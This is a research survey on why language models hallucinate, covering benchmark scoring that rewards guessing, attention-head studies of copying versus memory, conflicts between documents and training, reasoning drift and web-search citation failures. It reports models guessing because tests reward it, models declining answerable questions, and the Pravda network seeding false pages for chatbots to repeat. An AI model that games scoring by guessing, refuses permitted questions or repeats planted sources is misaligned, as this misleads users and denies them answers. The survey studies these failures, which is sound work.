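Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of training and testing models rewards guessing. The problem starts in initial training, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and a model can learn them only by reading them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that after initial training the model will give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthday questions. The share of facts that appear once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new to the model.

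Such errors are still avoidable. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none. Developers can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the most popular tests discourage it. Of the ten they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing is worth 0.2 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. A model that wants a high score should therefore always guess, however small the chance. The result changes if errors cost points. For a chance *p* of being right and a penalty *c* for being wrong,

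expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

With a penalty of 3, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2 points, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) and stating it in the question. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although they list it as 2.

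The scoring rule matters a lot for the closed-book questions in Cheng and colleagues' suite. OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more of them correctly than GPT-5 but declined far less often. GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it answered, compared with 58.2% for o3. The table also includes GPT-5 mini, which declined most of the questions, and gives each model's score per 100 questions under three penalties.

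| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | 57.0 | 15.9 | −66.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | −37.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 16.0 | −0.4 | −33.2 |

Compared with GPT-5, o3 gave about one more correct answer per 100 questions and ten more wrong ones. o3 ranks higher on accuracy, but a penalty of 0.13 points per error would reverse the order. At a penalty of 3 points, GPT-5 mini scores higher than both, and a model that declined every question would beat all three. The instructions didn't mention a penalty, and the models might have declined more often if they had. This is one reason Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty.

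FACTS Grounding doesn't reward a model for recognising missing evidence either, because its documents can always answer the request.

Kalai and colleagues didn't test their argument about scoring by training one model under each rule and comparing the two, and o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) supports a narrower version of the argument with an experiment. If developers train a model only on questions that its passages answer, nothing in the training penalises an unsupported answer. When the researchers added matched examples without support, the model learned to abstain when a search had missed the answer, and its accuracy on supported questions didn't measurably fall. They leave open whether this would work for partly relevant passages, like the family-only pages in Rayeed and colleagues' study.

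### How a model chooses between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues found that the internal calculations of ten open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, distinguish questions the models can answer from those they can't. If these models guess, it isn't because that distinction is missing. The tests used open questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0, and Musique questions with a necessary document removed.

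Nguyen and colleagues looked at the score that a model gives each possible first token of its reply. They identified the tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They then subtracted the highest score in the first group from the highest score in the second:

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

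A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so the choice is largely settled before the model writes its first word.

The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and datasets. But 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41% for a Gemma model with 4 billion. In these cases, the evidence against answering lowered the margin, but not below zero.

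Nguyen and colleagues identified which internal parts of each model could be switched off without affecting the margin, to find out where the choice between answering and abstaining is made. A small group of parts, typically about 5%, had most of the influence. A model processes text in a sequence of layers. The parts that favour answering mostly act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act in later ones, where they are often too weak to reverse the decision.

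Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the later parts, which favour abstaining, by as much as 1,000, but the models still leaned towards answering about as many unanswerable questions as before. By contrast, making the parts that favour answering ten times stronger almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

The model detects the problem and answers anyway, as one would expect if training had rewarded guessing. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine how training produced this behavior, so their findings fit Kalai and colleagues' theory but don't confirm it. The findings also come from small models and from test questions that researchers had mostly made unanswerable on purpose. Real questions may be harder to recognize as unanswerable when the source contains something close to an answer.

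### The cost of abstaining too often

A low fabrication rate means little by itself, because a model that always replies "The sources don't say" never fabricates anything but is useless. In Roig's first study, the tiny Llama 3.2 1B fabricated answers to 32.9% of the questions about missing facts at 128,000 tokens, compared with 47.1% for the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. But Llama 3.2 1B correctly answered only 7.8% of the questions about single documents that did contain the fact, while Maverick correctly answered 83.4%.

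Stronger models differ in the same way, but less starkly. Cheng and colleagues also tested models that could use a search tool. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 88.9% of the questions it answered and Gemini 3 Pro on 87.6%, so their answers were about equally reliable. But Claude declined 26.9% of the questions and Gemini only 4.4%, so Gemini answered 83.8% of all the questions correctly and Claude 65.0%. Some of Claude's caution may have been justified, since it might have got the declined questions wrong, but users would still have had to find those answers elsewhere.

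Joren and colleagues faced this trade-off when deciding how to use their sufficiency labels. They combined the label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would have discarded all the answers that models got right without sufficient context. Among the questions the system answered, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Because the method lets through answers that the context doesn't support, it suits a user who wants the truth from any source, but not a lawyer who needs only what is in the contract.

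Reducing fabrications doesn't always require more refusals. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether a model should answer, based on the activity of the parts of the model they had identified. Compared with using the model's own margin, the program made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So at least some unnecessary refusals come from poor use of information the model already has.

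The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone settling a pub argument may be happy with an answer that is 60% likely to be right, while a nurse checking a dose needs far more certainty. Kalai and colleagues agree that a penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. Stating a threshold at least gives the model a definite standard to meet.

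Often the best reply is a partial answer rather than a guess or a refusal. For the question about lovastatin, a model could say, "The passage says that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, but it doesn't say which type." This reply is fully grounded and gives the asker a narrower question to look up. Rayeed and colleagues' multiple-choice test had no such option, so a model had to name an exact disease or decline. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model unsure of a birthday could say "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". Most tests would give the vaguer answer no credit, even when the evidence supports nothing more precise.

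## How a model combines a source with what it learned in training

When a document and a model's memory give the same answer, nobody can tell from the answer which of them it came from. The faulty Harrison document separates the two, because it gives 1969 for *Wonderwall Music* and a model very likely remembers 1968. Suppose the model has written "It came out in November" and the next token is the year. (For simplicity, treat each year as a single token.)

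### The calculation behind one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to that list in two ways. The first is through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and mostly carries over information from those with the largest weights. A head that puts most of its weight on "1969" in the document can carry that year into the answer.

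The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on the list at one position without drawing on other tokens. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that these networks store much of a model's parametric knowledge. If the list already represents Harrison's first album, the network can add information that favours "1968".

After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it, so each score is roughly the sum of what the heads and the networks contributed. The numbers below are invented.

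| Next token | From attention heads | From feed-forward networks | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1968 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score, so "1969" is about 2.7 (*e*¹) times as likely as "1968". If the heads contributed two points less to "1969", the odds would reverse. Developers can also intervene from outside the model by adding points to tokens that occur in the source, as Zhang and colleagues do.

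### Heads that copy from the document

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that do the copying. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model couldn't answer without it. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Whenever the model wrote a token from the needle, the researchers checked which heads gave their largest weight to that same token in the text. Each head then received a score:

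retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. Only 3% to 6% of heads, which they call retrieval heads, averaged above 0.1. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. Models trained further for chat or for longer texts still used nearly the same retrieval heads, so the ability to copy seems to come from initial training.

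When the researchers then switched off a model's retrieval heads, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent answer with no support in the text. With only some of those heads off, it mentioned the sandwich but not the park. Switching off 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while switching off random other heads lowered scores much less.

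In a more realistic test, Mistral-7B answered questions about news articles too recent to be in its memory. Switching off retrieval heads lowered its score by as much as 23.1%, but made little difference on standard test questions that the model answered directly, presumably from memory. This contrast is good evidence that these heads are used specifically for copying. They also mattered when the model wrote out its reasoning first, since it had to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

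Models sometimes failed the needle test even with every head working. In some failures, the retrieval heads attended to the wrong passage. In others, they put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which carries little information, and the model made up an answer.

### Errors as weak copying and strong recall

The needles had no rival in the model's memory. Sun and colleagues studied the more ordinary case of a model that has a correct document and still writes something the document doesn't support. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B and RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries in which people had marked the hallucinations, with the source as the standard. They calculated two scores for each response:

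- The external context score takes the 10% of source tokens to which a head gives the most weight and measures how close they are in meaning to the token being written.
- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

Responses with hallucinations had lower context scores, and higher parametric scores in the later layers. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads. Sun and colleagues concluded that the heads usually attended to the right part of the source, but the model then lost the information, and the later feed-forward networks added too much from memory.

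The context score calls for some caution because an unsupported word will usually resemble the source less than a supported one does, whatever caused the error. That may be why 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads had lower scores on hallucinated responses, even though most heads in a model do little or no copying.

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads' weights and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes affected the probability of correct responses much more than the same changes made elsewhere in the model. This shows that correct answers depend on these parts, but it doesn't show that the same parts fail in everyday errors. The opposite intervention gives stronger evidence of that. When the two scores indicated a likely error, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the networks, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the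 resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

The scores also detect hallucinations, but only slightly better than other methods. Given one response with a hallucination and one without, the detector ranked them correctly about 75% of the time for Llama-2-7B, compared with 73% for the best rival method. For Llama-2-13B, the figures were 82% and 81%.

### What later work has added

Most later studies also use open-weight models, because researchers need access to a model's internal calculations to measure or switch off its parts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reproduced the finding that strengthening or weakening certain attention heads changes how often a model gives the true answer instead of a false one stated in its context. It also found that heads specialise by subject, more so in larger models, so a head that matters for one kind of fact may have little effect on another.

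Calling one part of a model "copying" and another "memory" is a simplification. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Jin and colleagues that switches off selected attention heads to make a model rely more on its context or more on its memory, so heads can promote remembered answers too. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that heads that promoted answers from the context could start to promote remembered ones after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the context and memory. A developer who permanently switched off the "memory heads" might therefore get unpredictable results.

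*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compared models before and after training them to copy more from their sources. The models' internal representations of knowledge from the source barely changed, while those of knowledge from earlier training changed a lot. Training them to copy seems to have worked by weakening their recall of that earlier knowledge, which fits the idea that the two kinds of knowledge compete for the same scores.

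Fouilhé and colleagues extended one measurement to 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They measured which of two competing answers a model favoured at each layer, and in every family the answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This matches Sun and colleagues' account, which involves late feed-forward networks. None of this work covers the large commercial models, so it is still unknown whether their errors arise in the same way. For those models, researchers can only supply a document that contradicts what the model learned in training and see which answer it gives.

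### When the source and the memory disagree

Early experiments of this kind gave conflicting results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and asked the question that the original passage answered. In 2023, Xie and colleagues had a model write a fluent new passage supporting a wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026) reports in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that models answered from memory about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the false passage about 96% of the time in the second.

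He attributes the difference to coherence. If someone replaces "London" with "Paris" in a passage, the passage may still mention the Thames. The studies also used different models, so the comparison is weak by itself. Fouilhé and colleagues made a better comparison by giving the same 31 models a bare false statement and then a coherent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

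*ClashEval* (2024) varied how far the document departed from the answer the model remembered. The table gives the overall results for cases where either the document or the remembered answer was right, but not both. Some answers matched neither, so the first two columns don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: followed the document | Document right: followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
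| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |

All five models followed a correct document much more often than a wrong one, but GPT-4o still replaced a correct answer with a false one in about six cases out of ten.

Jeripity Venkata tested the same conflict on newer models, using 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The document was a single false sentence. In one condition the model saw the document straight away, and in another it saw the document only after answering the question from memory in the previous turn. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

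| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect, at least for the three commercial models. They were given the same false sentence both times, and one line of instructions took them from always repeating it to rarely doing so.

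These percentages overstate how readily the models abandoned correct answers. Without a document, they answered only 40% (DeepSeek) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly, so for many questions they had no correct answer to abandon. They switched less often when the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95.3% of the obscure questions and 71.7% of the best known. One independent researcher did the study, and most of its questions are about films, books and other creative works, so it would be worth repeating on other subjects.

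Fouilhé and colleagues gave open-weight models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital, without telling them which source to trust. Larger models relied more on memory. Some of the smallest only appeared to follow the context, since they couldn't name the author of any book in the test and so had no remembered answer that conflicted with it. Post-training raised reliance on memory by 20.9 points in one group of Ministral models but lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3 models.

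The wording of the question mattered even more. Replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and letting the model finish the sentence could change its reliance on memory by as much as 95 points (the paper's abstract gives 80). A figure for how much a model relies on its documents therefore means little without the exact prompt.

### Which one the model should follow

Fouilhé and colleagues give an example of why models need to follow documents. Argentina were football's world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match will have learned that Argentina are champions, and a user who pastes in a report of the final wants the model to answer from the report. But a hoax page announcing that Norway had won would look much the same to the model. A model that always follows the document will repeat the hoax, while one that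 relies on its training instead will reject the real report too.

When a document and the model's memory disagree, the model should follow whichever is more reliable for that kind of question. Suppose the document is right with probability *d* and memory is right with probability *m*, independently. The probability that only the document is right is *d*(1 − *m*), and the probability that only memory is right is *m*(1 − *d*). The first is larger whenever *d* is greater than *m*.

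A document might be right 95% of the time. For an obscure film, the model's memory might be right 60% of the time, so when only one of them is right, it is the document about 13 times as often as memory. For the capital of Poland, memory might be right 99.9% of the time, so when only one is right, it is memory about 50 times as often as the document. It is therefore sensible for a model to hold on more firmly to famous facts when the aim is a true answer, as the models in Jeripity Venkata's study did.

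The arithmetic doesn't apply when the user wants to know what a text contains, such as the delivery date in a contract. It also fails for recent events, where the model's memory may be reliable about the past but out of date. The model can't always tell from a question which of these cases applies, so the user or the developer has to specify it.

| Situation | What should decide | Instruction to give |
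|---|---|---|
| A date in a contract | The document | Answer only from the contract, even if it looks wrong. |
| A recent event, from a trusted report | The document | Treat this report as newer than your training. |
| A well-known fact, from an unfamiliar website | Memory | Use your own knowledge. The page may contain errors. |
| The Harrison question | Both | Give the document's date, then say separately if you remember a different one. |

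Jeripity Venkata tested instructions like the first and third. He suggests that telling a model to check unverified sources against its memory might also protect it from deliberately planted false text, but says this remains untested. The person asking may also not know how reliable the document is, in which case the last instruction is the safest because it at least reveals the conflict.

### Long contexts and the position of the evidence

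A model can also drift from a source because the evidence is buried among other text. Since a head's weights add up to 1, every extra token competes for a share. Suppose the relevant token's attention score is *s* points higher than that of every other token, and there are *n* tokens in all. Its weight is then

weight = *eˢ* / (*eˢ* + *n* − 1)

If an attention head scores one token 8 points above all the others, and the others score equally, that token gets 75% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in one of 100,000. To keep 75% in the longer text, it would need a lead of about 12.6 points. Real heads don't score all the other tokens equally, and the needle tests show that models can find a sentence among 50,000 tokens. But the calculation shows why a head that works well on a page may not be selective enough for a book.

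Fouilhé and colleagues measured the effect of much shorter additions. They placed a false statement about a capital first, then some filler, then the question. The results didn't follow a simple rule:

- With 128 tokens about plant cells in between, the share of answers taken from the context rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, an older research model.
- The same filler lowered that share by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in Ministral models, although a few models in both families went the other way.
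- Filler related to the question was more consistently harmful. In Pythia models of virtually every size, a list of other countries' capitals, or an encyclopedia description of the country with the capital removed, made the model less likely to use the statement, and more so as the filler grew.

The last result matters most for real documents, where the text around the evidence is usually about the same subject. For example, a lease appears among other leases, as in Roig's tests, and a company's profit for one year appears next to the previous year's.

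Fouilhé and colleagues also moved the false statement to the middle of the filler and to just before the question. They report that position, phrasing and the type of filler can each change the outcome by tens of points. Their longest filler was only 1,024 tokens, so their results don't show how position matters in a file of several hundred pages. An organisation with long documents would need to test its own system by placing the same fact near the beginning, middle and end.

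### Reasoning steps that leave the source

Each step a reasoning model writes becomes part of the context for later steps, so those steps can rely on a claim that no source supports. Pham and colleagues' GRACE test measures how often steps go wrong and in what way. Ten models answered questions from supplied passages, citing the passages as they reasoned, and people labelled 2,044 steps from 437 chains of reasoning. A step passed if the passages supported each of its claims or the claims followed logically from them.

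On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, 44% to 49% of the steps failed. On logic questions from exams, which use a single passage, about 30% failed. The test uses difficult chains of steps, so these rates overstate failures in ordinary use, but the kinds of error are still informative. On the Wikipedia questions, 46.2% of the failures were claims that no passage supported, including facts from outside the passages. In others, the model contradicted a passage, attached a fact to the wrong person, or missed information in the passages. On the logic questions, the most common errors were misreading the argument and drawing a conclusion stronger than the passage allowed.

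*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) examined how a strong association from training can distort a model's reasoning. In one example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to be there. The study used 500 everyday questions of this type, each containing everything needed for the right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong action suggested by the association 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%.

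Their larger test has 2,925 descriptions, each fitting two similar scientists except for one fact that rules one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names from memory, with little or much reasoning. In a second condition, they also received both scientists' profiles.

| Model | Little reasoning | More reasoning | Profiles supplied, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% wrong | 3.2% wrong | 0% wrong |
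| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

In many of the errors, the model could recall the facts it needed but hadn't used them when it compared the two people. Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding facts separately, and in 61% of the errors Claude made with little reasoning, it answered both questions correctly. Putting the same facts in the context nearly eliminated the errors, which is a strong argument for supplying a source even when a model probably knows the answer.

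Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a mathematical model in which the language model chooses the candidate answer with the more frequent association in the training text. The derivation assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative odds of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. A simple version of the theory also failed their test, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They suggest that links between a person and a particular award or field matter instead of fame, but they couldn't check this without access to the training data. They used Gemini to help write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with those of the other models.

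More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal in this test, and reasoning also reduced hallucinations in Fan and colleagues' benchmark. The rewards used in training may matter more. Pham and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters by rewarding only correct final answers. Its score on the Wikipedia questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of its steps that one judge model rated as supported fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded supported steps, the share rose to 74.6% and the answers improved slightly more. Rewarding only answers lowered the share by about two points in a model with 8 billion parameters and didn't lower it in one with 4 billion.

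In their October 2026 survey, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues looked for firmer evidence that better reasoning reduces accuracy. They examined 58 sources and found no controlled comparison in which one change both improved reasoning and made the model's facts less reliable. They consider the question unresolved because most comparisons involve models that differ in many ways at once. Pham and colleagues' smallest model comes close to showing this tradeoff, but its reasoning became less supported by the passages, and they didn't measure whether the unsupported steps were false.

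## Web search and citations

In most of the tests so far, the model received a document. Chat assistants can also search the web for their own sources, which lets them use facts they never learned in training and link to the pages they found. But some of those pages will contain outdated or false information, and a link beside a sentence doesn't guarantee that the page supports it.

### From question to cited answer

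Suppose a visitor to Skerra, an invented island, asks, "When is the last ferry back on Sunday?" The right answer is 17:30. An assistant typically goes through six steps:

1. It turns the question into one or more queries, such as "Skerra ferry Sunday timetable".
2. The search engine returns a list of pages, usually with a short excerpt from each.
3. The model chooses which pages to rely on and may open them in full.
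4. If the pages disagree, it decides which to follow.
5. It writes the answer.
6. It attaches links to the claims.

The table gives one possible failure for each step.

| Step | Failure | Does the cited page support the answer? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming queries | The query leaves out "Sunday", and the model presents the weekday time, 18:15, as Sunday's. | No | No |
| Retrieving pages | The search misses the timetable, so the model gives 17:30 from memory and links to the ferry company's home page. | No | Yes |
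| Choosing pages | The model opens only a travel blog from 2023, which gives 19:00. | Yes | No |
| Reconciling pages | The model finds both the blog and the current timetable, and follows the blog. | Yes | No |
| Writing | The timetable gives 17:30, but the model writes 17:50. | No | No |
| Attaching citations | The model takes 17:30 from the timetable but links to the blog. | No | Yes |

If we tested only for grounding, both answers of 19:00 would pass, and the visitor would miss the boat. An accuracy test alone would pass both answers of 17:30, although no one could confirm the time from either link.

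Harder questions need several queries. One question in Cheng and colleagues' FACTS suite asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. A model has to find out who created the series, list his films and compare their release dates. If it misidentifies the creator, the rest of its answer could be well sourced but about the wrong person.

The user can also introduce the mistake. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article about February 2026 tests that used questions based on BBC News reports in six languages, gives the example of a question with a wrong name in it. It also notes that a model may fail to extract facts from a page in a language that its training covered poorly.

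Researchers disagree about which step limits models most. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes how models judged claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. When the researchers supplied the most relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best setup reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without them. They concluded that lack of access to the right information limits models, not how they reason about it.

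But a summary of a fact-check largely reveals the verdict. The experiment therefore shows that the models can use a page that states the answer plainly, but it doesn't test how well they would do with a long research paper.

### Outdated, conflicting and unreliable pages

A web page can go out of date before a model reads it. DIGIT reported that a BBC study of chatbots' answers about the news found errors, including a claim that Nicola Sturgeon was still first minister of Scotland, though she had left office in 2023. A larger study later found that chatbots had trouble staying current on new European leaders and the new pope, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

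Neither account shows whether the chatbots had read old pages or answered from outdated training data. If they had read old pages, a developer would need to improve how pages are chosen; if they had relied on training data, the developer would need to make the model search more often. Preferring recent pages only partly solves the problem, because a blog post from this morning can repeat last year's ferry times, and an old reference book is still a good source for an album released in 1968.

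A page can also be right for one place and wrong for another. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Many adults in England, for instance, pay for prescriptions, but people in Wales don't. A model that used a page written for England to tell someone in Cardiff to expect a charge would repeat the page faithfully but give the wrong answer.

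When web pages disagree, counting the pages on each side is a poor way to decide, because some may have copied others. Suppose a page is three times as likely to carry a claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Three pages whose writers checked the claim independently multiply the odds that it is true by 3³, or 27. If two of the writers copied the third, the three pages together multiply the odds by only 3. A model can rarely tell who copied whom, although identical wording or a shared mistake suggests copying.

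Propagandists publish false claims for chatbots to find and repeat. The Decoder describes the Pravda network as about 150 Moscow-based sites designed to flood the internet with disinformation for AI systems to pick up. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims. One claim, that the leader of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", came from a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio of his voice. Euronews (2025) reported that six of the chatbots repeated it as fact and that several linked to Pravda sites as their source. Those answers could have passed a grounding test, because such a test checks only whether an answer matches its source.

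Blocking the Pravda sites doesn't necessarily keep their stories out of a chatbot's answers. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites directly in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

In NewsGuard's tests, the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. ITdaily's *AI models cite incorrect new sources* presents this as a decline in reliability, but it also reports that refusals fell from 31% to zero. If the chatbots' other answers were all correct, correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65% of all questions. But among the questions they answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%. The tests used questions about known falsehoods, so the error rate on ordinary questions is probably lower.

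State-controlled news outlets are harder to classify as sources. In a May 2026 study of four chatbots, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited one, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). A Chinese state outlet is a reasonable source for Beijing's position but a poor one for whether that position is justified, and readers can't take this into account if the answer doesn't name the outlet.

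### Testing search with known answers

FACTS Search, another part of Cheng and colleagues' suite, measures how well models find answers using a search engine. It has 1,884 questions, 890 public and 994 private. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, and receives the same description of it, so differences in the scores come from how the models search and read. For the same reason, the scores don't predict how well a commercial assistant does with its own search engine.

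There are four types of question.

| Type | Number | How the questions were made | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single search doesn't easily answer. | How many solo studio albums had the person with the most followed Instagram account in 2017 released before then? |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software took a question based on Wikipedia and replaced its subject with a description. | In what month of 2017 did the European regulator give "orphan" (rare-disease) status to a drug identified only by its database number? |
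| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several Wikipedia articles. | What is the sum of the birth years of three particular Olympic boxers? |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software linked facts in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things. | What is the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*? |

Such questions are hard because the model has to get every fact right. In the boxer question, a model that finds each of the three birth years correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets the sum right only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

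Three people checked every answer. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if all three agreed that the answer was correct, was the only possible one and was unlikely to change within five years. They also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then graded the replies. In the table below, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct and declined answers.

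| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 4.4% | 11.8% | 3.39 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 4.28 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 5.4% | 19.3% | 4.50 |
| o3 | 74.8% | 7.3% | 17.9% | 4.64 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 16.9% | 9.9% | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 22.2% | 8.0% | 4.02 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 22.5% | 9.6% | 3.97 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 67.3% | 20.9% | 11.8% | 4.74 |
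| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.3% | 22.6% | 11.1% | 4.49 |
| o4-mini | 66.2% | 7.2% | 26.6% | 4.66 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 65.0% | 26.9% | 8.1% | 4.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 3.7% | 31.7% | 3.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 12.6% | 23.5% | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 13.0% | 24.6% | 3.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 21.5% | 18.5% | 3.38 |

(For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the summary table for the whole suite gives 74.5% correct.)

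GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.1 Opus answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-4.1 gave about four times as many wrong answers. Models that searched more often didn't reliably answer more questions correctly. The rank correlation between the number of searches and the share correct was only 0.32, and the best model searched less than most.

The models also differ less here than on the suite's closed-book questions, where scores ran from 16% to 76%. GPT-5 mini had almost the lowest score on those questions but is in the middle of this table. The two tests use different questions, but the comparison suggests that search partly makes up for a weak memory.

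Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* objects that Google built the test and Google's model leads it. The filtering doesn't explain that lead, because it removed questions that earlier Gemini models could answer. This lowers those models' scores and may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash came last.

A bigger limitation is that the grader checks only the final answer, so a model that found the right film but linked to the wrong page would get full marks. The test also leaves out most of the questions for which old pages are a problem, because the answers had to be stable for years.

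### Real sources that don't support the claim

HalluHard, the benchmark that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, checks the citations themselves. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

- 250 about law, most of them from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools
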